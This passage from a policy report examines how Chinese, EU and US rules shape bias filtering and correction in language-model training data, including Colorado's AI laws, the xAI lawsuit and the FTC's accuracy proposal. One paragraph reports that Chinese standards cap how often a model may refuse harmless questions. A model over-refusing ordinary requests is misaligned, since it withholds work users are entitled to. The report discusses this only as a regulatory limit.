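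The limits also make it hard to train deliberately on toxic text. The 4chan board that Li and colleagues used would almost certainly fail the source check, and even their smallest addition, 5% of the training data, would put the collection below the required 96%. Keeping harmful passages and labelling them, as some researchers have tried, conflicts with the instruction to filter such content out. The EU's rules for general-purpose models contain no comparable limits.

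Chinese standards limit how often a model may refuse harmless questions. TC260 required a set of at least 500 of these questions, on subjects such as ethnicity, gender, age and health, and allowed a model to refuse no more than 5% of a sample. The standards do not limit how much harmless text a filter may remove from the training data, so a provider that wants to be sure of passing has a reason to filter too much.

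The rules on variety cover the sources of data, not the groups of people represented in it. Each language and type of data must have several sources, and the companion standard adds that each source must supply at least 1% of its type. If every website counted as a separate source, a provider could use at most 100 websites per language, so the standard presumably means broader kinds of source. On that reading, two large suppliers could meet the rule even if neither published anything by members of an ethnic minority.

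Providers that use foreign data, including data from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, must combine it with a reasonable share of domestic data. The 2024 document also banned the use of information blocked under Chinese internet law, though the 2025 section on training data does not repeat this. Both rules favour text that mainland censors have already allowed.

The companion standard requires providers to build separate keyword lists and classifiers for each language, which could improve coverage because existing systems for detecting hate speech perform very unevenly across languages. It also recommends taking grammar and context into account. It is uncertain how much any of these rules affect practice. The American research centre that translated the 2025 standard doubts that regulators can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly.

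| | EU, high-risk systems | EU, general-purpose models | China, public generative services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful text in training data | No numerical limit | No numerical limit | At most 5% per source, then filtering of all data |
| Bias | Examine the data and reduce bias | Document methods for detecting it | Prevent discrimination and filter out discriminatory content |
| Coverage | Representative enough for the intended use | No requirement | Several sources per language and type of data |
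| Start | December 2027 or August 2028 | Already applies | Already applies, though the standards are recommendations |

### How copyright narrows coverage

Laws with other aims also affect whose writing is used to train a model. In 2018 the legal scholar Amanda Levendowski argued that copyright pushes AI developers towards sources that are legally safe but biased. Material that anyone may reuse is often old or official, and seldom represents the full range of what people write.

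GPT-NL is a language model funded by the Dutch government, and its developers take copyright very seriously. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (van Oort, Brinkkemper et al., 2026) describes the openly available part of the model's training data, which has about 36 billion tokens of Dutch and 207 billion of English, as well as German, Danish and computer code.

The team accepted ordinary text only if it was in the public domain or had a licence that allowed commercial use and adaptation without requiring adaptations to carry the same licence. This ruled out Wikipedia, whose licence has that requirement, because the team thought a court might treat a language model as an adaptation of its training data. To replace Wikipedia, the team turned facts from Wikidata into Dutch sentences and had a language model rephrase them.

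Almost no web text remained in the collection. The researchers began with about 2.8 billion Dutch tokens from web pages that appeared to have Creative Commons licences. They then checked by hand the licences of domains with more than 250,000 words, and kept only the domains whose licence they could confirm. That left 37 million words and excluded small personal websites, whatever their licence.

Documents from councils, government, parliament and the courts make up about 63% of the Dutch text. Another 17% consists of YouTube transcripts that the team translated from English and Spanish to add a wider range of speakers. About three quarters of the English text comes from public-domain collections, much of it old books and newspapers. This mix of sources supports Levendowski's argument, because very little of the Dutch text is recent, informal writing by ordinary Dutch speakers.

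Van Oort and colleagues also had reasons unrelated to copyright for avoiding the open web. They argue that Reddit and Common Crawl may contain a lot of discriminatory, offensive or outdated opinion, and they hoped curated sources would reduce harmful bias. But their archives also contain a lot of harmful content. They kept the archives for their value as a record of Dutch culture, and planned to repeat risky collections less often during training. They also adjusted their language filter for each collection, because a standard setting might remove text in dialects as insufficiently Dutch.

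The paper documents the data but does not test a trained model for bias, so it can't show whether this approach produces fairer results. Official prose may be free of slurs and still contain little about how minorities see themselves. Century-old text again raises the problem of value-lock, in which a model preserves attitudes that society has since abandoned.

GPT-NL's restrictions went further than EU law clearly requires. The law allows developers to copy publicly available text for data mining unless the owner has opted out in a machine-readable way. The team set stricter limits because no available tool could reliably detect every form of opt-out. Paying for data can make up for some of the lost coverage. The full GPT-NL model was trained on about 25 billion more Dutch tokens under agreements with news publishers and other partners. These added recent material, but mostly from professional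 writers.

Privacy rules can similarly exclude personal testimony. The State Administration for Market Regulation tells Chinese providers to get separate consent from each person whose health data or other sensitive information they use for training. Unless another legal ground applies, a provider would need to contact the writer of every blog about living with a disability, and most providers would probably leave those blogs out.

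### What public summaries reveal

People who suspect that a filter has removed their community's writing need a way to check. The EU requires a "sufficiently detailed" public summary of a general-purpose model's training content, and California has a similar law. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) argues that the disclosures so far are too vague to hold anyone to account or to show whether a dataset puts particular groups at a disadvantage.

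The EU summaries for GPT-6 Astra and Muse Spark support this criticism. They disclose that filters exist, but not which words or scores exclude a page or how much of the removed text was harmless. Orr notes that copyright lawsuits give companies another reason to disclose little.

Orr thinks more detailed lists of contents would not solve the problem, because they would still omit why material was included or excluded. For example, outsiders don't know how Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's crawlers select pages. Earlier research on crawlers suggests that page selection can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites.

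Knowing why a developer used a filter would help, but a filter chosen for a sensible reason can still work badly. Researchers discovered how unevenly the C4 blocklist affected different dialects only because they could compare the data with and without it. A summary that reported removal rates by language, dialect and subject, and included a sample of removed pages, would let outsiders look for the same problem in newer models without the developer having to publish the whole dataset.

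EU regulators can already ask for more than the public sees, including the documentation Annex XI requires on how a provider selected and filtered its data. But the Act gives researchers and affected communities no right to read that documentation, although they may be the most likely to notice what is missing from the data.

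## Can correcting bias conflict with US law and policy?

In the United States, an employer can break the law by leaving a biased hiring model uncorrected or by correcting it in the wrong way. The conflict is sharpest when a correction uses an applicant's race or sex to change the result. Since 2025, the federal government has also objected to other kinds of correction and pressured states that require companies to prevent discrimination by AI. None of these federal measures calls for developers to train on unfiltered data.

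### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment means treating people worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex, and a plaintiff must prove intent. Disparate impact means using a rule that is neutral on its face but disadvantages a protected group, whatever the intent. JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies* (2026) traces disparate-impact claims to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 Supreme Court case. Congress added them to Title VII, the main federal law on job discrimination, in 1991. An employer can defend such a rule by showing that the business needs it. For example, a requirement to lift 100 pounds may exclude more women than men, and it is legal only if business necessity justifies it, according to Parsons Behle & Latimer's *DOJ Issues Opinion Stating EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Are Unconstitutional* (2026).

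Suppose an employer uses a model to score applicants for accounting jobs and interviews everyone who scores at least 70. The model deducts ten points for a career break of more than a year. 100 of 200 men pass, but only 70 of 200 women do. The women's pass rate is 35% and the men's is 50%, a ratio of 0.70, which is below the four-fifths threshold that US agencies have long treated as a warning sign of disparate impact.

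If the employer lowered the pass mark for women to 65, a man with 67 points would be denied an interview that a woman with the same score would get, because of his sex. That is disparate treatment, and the 1991 law that codified disparate impact also forbids employers to use different cut-off scores by race or sex. The employer could instead stop deducting points for career breaks, which would probably narrow the gap while keeping the same rule for men and women.

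Some lawyers would question the motive for even this neutral change, since the employer made it because of the results for women. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because White candidates had outscored minority candidates. The majority held that employers may consider fairness to every race while designing a test, but that they need strong evidence that keeping the results would violate disparate-impact law before they discard them.

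Justice Antonin Scalia went further in a separate opinion, arguing that disparate-impact law often makes employers base decisions on racial outcomes, and that this is itself discrimination. Under the majority's reasoning, correcting a model before anyone applies is much safer than changing scores afterwards, but it might also be suspect under Scalia's if race was the reason for the correction.

### Which corrections use race or sex?

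Training a model to give the same score when only the name changes makes it less sensitive to race and sex, so it should help with both doctrines. The activation edit that Karvonen and Marks tested has much the same effect, although they needed descriptions labelled by race to find what to remove. Balancing pretraining data uses information about people's sex but makes no decision about any applicant. Raising one group's scores in a final step would be the easiest method to challenge.

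Some models in Karvonen and Marks's tests favoured minority applicants. A White applicant rejected by an employer using such a model has the same protection from disparate treatment as anyone else, but would struggle to prove intent if the employer didn't know about the model's preference. An employer that discovered the preference and kept using the model would probably have a weaker defence.

### Federal agencies turn against disparate impact

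In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to deprioritize disparate-impact enforcement. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the disparate-impact guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that handles job discrimination, are unconstitutional. It reasoned that the government may not pressure employers into decisions motivated by race. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) notes that the opinion does not amend Title VII or bind courts. Arnall Golden Gregory's *DOJ Concludes Title VII Disparate Impact Liability Is Unconstitutional* (2026) adds that private disparate-impact claims remain available unless courts rule otherwise.

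The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, then announced that it would stop bringing disparate-impact claims. The FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims* argues that racial balancing is the only reliable protection against such claims. As the career-break example shows, a company can instead drop a criterion that the job doesn't require. But the argument has some merit, because almost every criterion affects some group more than others. A company that can't predict which criteria a court will accept might aim for equal numbers.

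The FTC also criticises estimating people's race from their surnames and addresses when nobody has recorded it, citing high error rates for minorities. However, employers that lack these records have no other way to compare real outcomes by race.

Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the Justice Department's opinion makes it harder for employers to decide whether to keep testing for unintentional bias. State laws differ. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) describes a new Connecticut law that lets courts count anti-bias testing in an employer's favour and a Texas law that requires intent for discrimination claims.

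The case for disparate-impact law is especially strong for AI. Free Press' *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice* points out that most algorithmic models aren't designed to discriminate but reflect people's inputs and design choices. The FTC replies that judges are good at detecting a discriminatory motive behind a neutral rule. But there may be no such motive when a model has learned from web text to rate African American English lower.

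### Colorado's first AI law

Colorado passed Senate Bill 24-205 in 2024. It covered AI systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, "consequential decisions" about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. It required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination", which it defined to include both unlawful differential treatment and unlawful impact.

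Developers also had to give deployers documentation of discrimination risks and a summary of how they had governed their data. Deployers needed a risk management policy and a detailed impact assessment. Unlike the EU's AI Act, the law did not set a separate standard for how representative the training data had to be.

One exception to the definition became central to the later lawsuit. It covered systems used solely to expand a pool of applicants, customers or participants to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination", so it didn't give employers general permission to prefer one group when choosing whom to hire.

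Industry criticised the law, and Governor Jared Polis had reservations when he signed it. Legislators failed to agree on amendments in 2025 and postponed the law's start from February to 30 June 2026.

### xAI's lawsuit and the Justice Department's claim

On 9 April 2026 xAI, which develops the Grok language model, sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, in federal court. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) mainly argues that the law violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech. xAI argues that the state would force it to change Grok's output to fit a contested view of racial justice, because the law requires developers to prevent some kinds of differential treatment but permits others.

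In its complaint against Colorado, xAI treats the choice of training data as part of building the model and says that developers have to decide which sources to include. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* reports xAI's claim that developing a model is an "expressive act" and that Colorado's AI law would force changes to training data and system prompts. xAI also argued that the law was too vague, regulated business outside Colorado and violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

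The law required "reasonable care" but did not prescribe a particular change to the data or the model. A developer might have met that standard by testing for discrimination, warning customers or discouraging risky uses. xAI's claim that it would have to alter Grok is therefore an inference, which would be plausible if tests had found a bias that warnings could not address.

The speech argument is also stronger for some uses than for others. A state that dictated how Grok explains the history of racism would be interfering with speech, but a score used to decide who gets an interview is harder to defend as speech. xAI's complaint lists résumé screening among Grok's uses. The ACLU's *AI Policy Statement; Matter No. P264200* (2026), which comments on a separate federal proposal, likewise treats some uses of AI models as protected speech and others as unprotected.

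The Justice Department asked to join the case on 24 April, and the court agreed. The Justice Department (2026) argues that Colorado violated equal protection both by requiring companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact and by exempting discrimination meant to advance diversity. The objection to disparate impact resembles Scalia's, and if a court accepted it, many other state laws might be at risk. The objection to the exemption is narrower, and a state could address it by deleting a few words.

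On 27 April, a magistrate judge stayed enforcement of the law at the joint request of xAI and Weiser, without ruling on the constitutional claims, so Colorado has not had to defend the law in full. According to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026), the order gave xAI 28 days after new legislation or final rules to file a new request for an injunction or, if necessary, an amended complaint. Weiser had called the law "really problematic" before the Justice Department stepped in, and his office declined to comment when it did.

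### What the replacement law dropped

Polis signed a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 14 May 2026. It covers automated technology that materially influences important decisions such as hiring. The table compares Arnold & Porter's account of the old duties with the text of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026).

| Subject | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
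| Preventing discrimination | Reasonable care by developers and deployers | No separate duty, but existing state anti-discrimination law applies |
| Developer's documentation | Included discrimination risks and a summary of data governance | Intended and harmful uses, known limits and risks, and categories of training data as far as known |
| Deployer's checks | Risk management policy, impact assessment and, in some cases, annual reviews | None of these |
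| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Required from developers | Not required |

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group that supports state AI laws, objects to these cuts. Its *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) describes the removed duties as important safety and testing requirements. It also notes that individuals still cannot sue under the act, though they keep their rights under existing discrimination law.

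Deployers must now tell people in advance that they use such a system. If the outcome is bad for a person, deployers must explain the system's role within 30 days and offer human review where commercially reasonable. The reviewer must consider the underlying evidence, have authority to change the decision and not simply defer to the model. Such a review could help an applicant whom the model misjudged but, like other human review, may miss patterns across applicants.

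Many providers of general-purpose models may have few duties under the new law. It exempts a chatbot that nobody markets, configures or intends for important decisions, provided that its usage policy forbids using it for them. A developer is also not liable for discrimination that results from a use it never intended or advertised. If the developer and the company using the model both contributed to the discrimination, courts divide responsibility according to fault, and neither company can use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination to the other. An employer that ignored the policy and used a general chatbot to rank accountants could be the only company liable.

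The act's repeal of the old law also takes effect only on 1 January 2027. Read literally, the act left the old duties in effect from 30 June, but the stay prevented enforcement. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* also reports that Weiser said he would not enforce those duties over the summer.

The suit was still pending in October, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026). EPIC expects the new law may make some or all of xAI's claims moot because it removed many of the disputed provisions.

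Weiser's department published draft rules on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least 12 months between the final rules and the start of the duties. The department kept the 1 January start date but said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations". EPIC and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules. On 20 November, the law was still due to start on 1 January (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

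### Rules for models that the federal government buys

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", on 23 July 2025. It sets two principles for large language models that federal agencies buy. The "truth-seeking" principle requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, be historically accurate, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The "ideological neutrality" principle bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's outputs, unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily see them.

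Russell Vought, the director of the White House budget office, issued detailed guidance that December. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Memo M-26-04; Vought, 2025) requires agencies to put both principles into new contracts and, where practicable, existing ones. These rules govern only what agencies buy, though a company that sells one model to everyone may prefer not to maintain a separate federal version.

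Every seller must provide a usage policy, documentation such as a model card, resources for users and a way to report bad outputs. If an agency needs more assurance, it may ask about:

- **Pretraining and post-training:** steps that affect how factual the outputs are, and any development outside the United States.
- **System prompts:** instructions for questions where reliable information is incomplete, contradictory or open to interpretation.
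- **Filters:** the types of output that moderation and safety filters restrict.
- **Bias tests:** results and methods, such as pairs of prompts on political topics.
- **Other governments' rules:** changes made to comply with any regulation that isn't from the US federal government.
- **Resellers' changes:** any fine-tuning, prompts or filters that a seller has added to another company's model.

Vought advises agencies not to demand sensitive technical data, such as model weights, where possible. His list of questions does not specifically cover what a developer removed from the pretraining data, although a data filter could count as a step that affects factuality. The question about other governments' rules would cover changes made to comply with Colorado or EU rules.

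A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose its contract. The memo does not apply to national security systems, though it encourages agencies to follow it there. It expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

Neither principle mentions disparate impact or forbids bias mitigation. A correction like the one that made Gemini draw Black Nazi soldiers would fail the test of historical accuracy. Training a model to ignore names when it scores job applications would not obviously breach either principle, because a name is not evidence of skill.

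### The FTC's proposal on state laws

In December 2025 Trump ordered the FTC to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require companies to alter "truthful outputs". The FTC voted 2–0 to publish a proposed policy statement, which it announced on 1 July 2026. The proposed statement relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices.

The FTC (2026) argues that companies may deceive consumers if they distort outputs to pursue undisclosed ideological goals. A passage reproduced in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) extends this argument to companies that steer outputs to comply with state law. A company might avoid deception by disclosing that its model has aims other than those users would expect. The FTC concludes that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly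 preempted", or overridden by federal law, to the extent that the two conflict.

The FTC's claim about Colorado depends on the inference that liability for discrimination puts "pressure" on developers to alter outputs. The agency also argues that the 2026 law raises many of the same concerns as the old one, but the new law does not mention disparate impact or require any change to outputs. A developer that does change its model may still be able to comply with both federal and Colorado law by disclosing the change, which weakens the argument that the laws conflict.

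Critics of the proposal want the FTC to withdraw it. In joint comments with other groups, EFF (2026), a digital rights organisation, argues that the proposal would have the FTC judge which outputs are accurate enough, in violation of the First Amendment. It also argues that the FTC lacks the authority to override state AI laws. Free-speech arguments therefore appear on both sides, since xAI used them against Colorado. In *AI Policy Statement, Matter No. P264200* (2026), the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and eight other groups also asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal.

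The FTC's announcement of the proposal concerns undisclosed distortion, which would not cover an accurate account of slavery. Some critics go further than the announcement supports, including Free Press, which warns that the FTC could punish a company whose model includes information about slavery. Still, vague terms such as "ideological" could make companies cautious.

Comments on the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) closed on 31 July, and the official record still listed it as a proposal at the end of August. Even if the FTC finalizes the statement, the courts would have to decide whether federal law overrides Colorado's.

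### Does correcting bias make a model less accurate?

The FTC's theory assumes that a correction can replace an accurate result with a less accurate one. In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, NCLC, a group of consumer lawyers, accuses the FTC of falsely claiming that any attempt to address bias makes a system less accurate.

Correcting bias can make a model more or less accurate. If a model marks down a good accountant for writing in African American English, removing that penalty makes its judgement of accounting skill more accurate. But a correction that leads the model to misstate the share of nurses who are women makes it less accurate.

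Hiring scores are harder to assess because no database records who the best applicant was. A model may accurately predict whom a company hired in the past and still reproduce its recruiters' prejudices. *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), a commentary by the law firm ZwillGen, argues that the FTC misunderstands both how developers build AI systems and what "accurate" means. An employer that asks for the most qualified accountant presumably also expects the model not to discriminate illegally, so a correction that prevents this need not defeat the employer's expectations.

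### Which stages do the rules affect?

| Measure | Stage it mainly affects | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SB 24-205 | All stages, through the duty of reasonable care | Never enforced |
| SB 26-189 | Deployment, plus a description of the training data | Due to start on 1 January 2027 |
| Executive Order 14319 and M-26-04 | Post-training, system prompts and output filters, with some questions about pretraining | Apply to federal purchases |
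| FTC proposal | Any deliberate steering of outputs, and what the company tells customers | Proposed |

None of these measures expressly favours unfiltered data. xAI's free-speech argument doesn't either, because it would protect a company that filters heavily as much as one that keeps everything. xAI's complaint also cites research on the importance of removing low-quality text.

The federal measures could still discourage some corrections because they focus on developers' deliberate choices. A model that absorbs a stereotype from the web does not breach the ban on intentionally encoding ideological judgements, but an agency might object to the training that removes the stereotype. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* explains that the FTC proposal also targets deliberate design and training choices, not accidental errors. A cautious developer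 might therefore leave a bias alone. However, any model the federal government buys must still meet the truth-seeking principle, whatever the developer intended, and raw web text contains many falsehoods.

Arnold & Porter advise developers to be able to show that they changed outputs for disclosed, legitimate reasons. For instance, a provider could disclose that it trained its model to score applications equally when they differ only in the applicant's name, and publish the test results. That would be easier to defend under both state and federal rules than an undisclosed adjustment in favour of one group.
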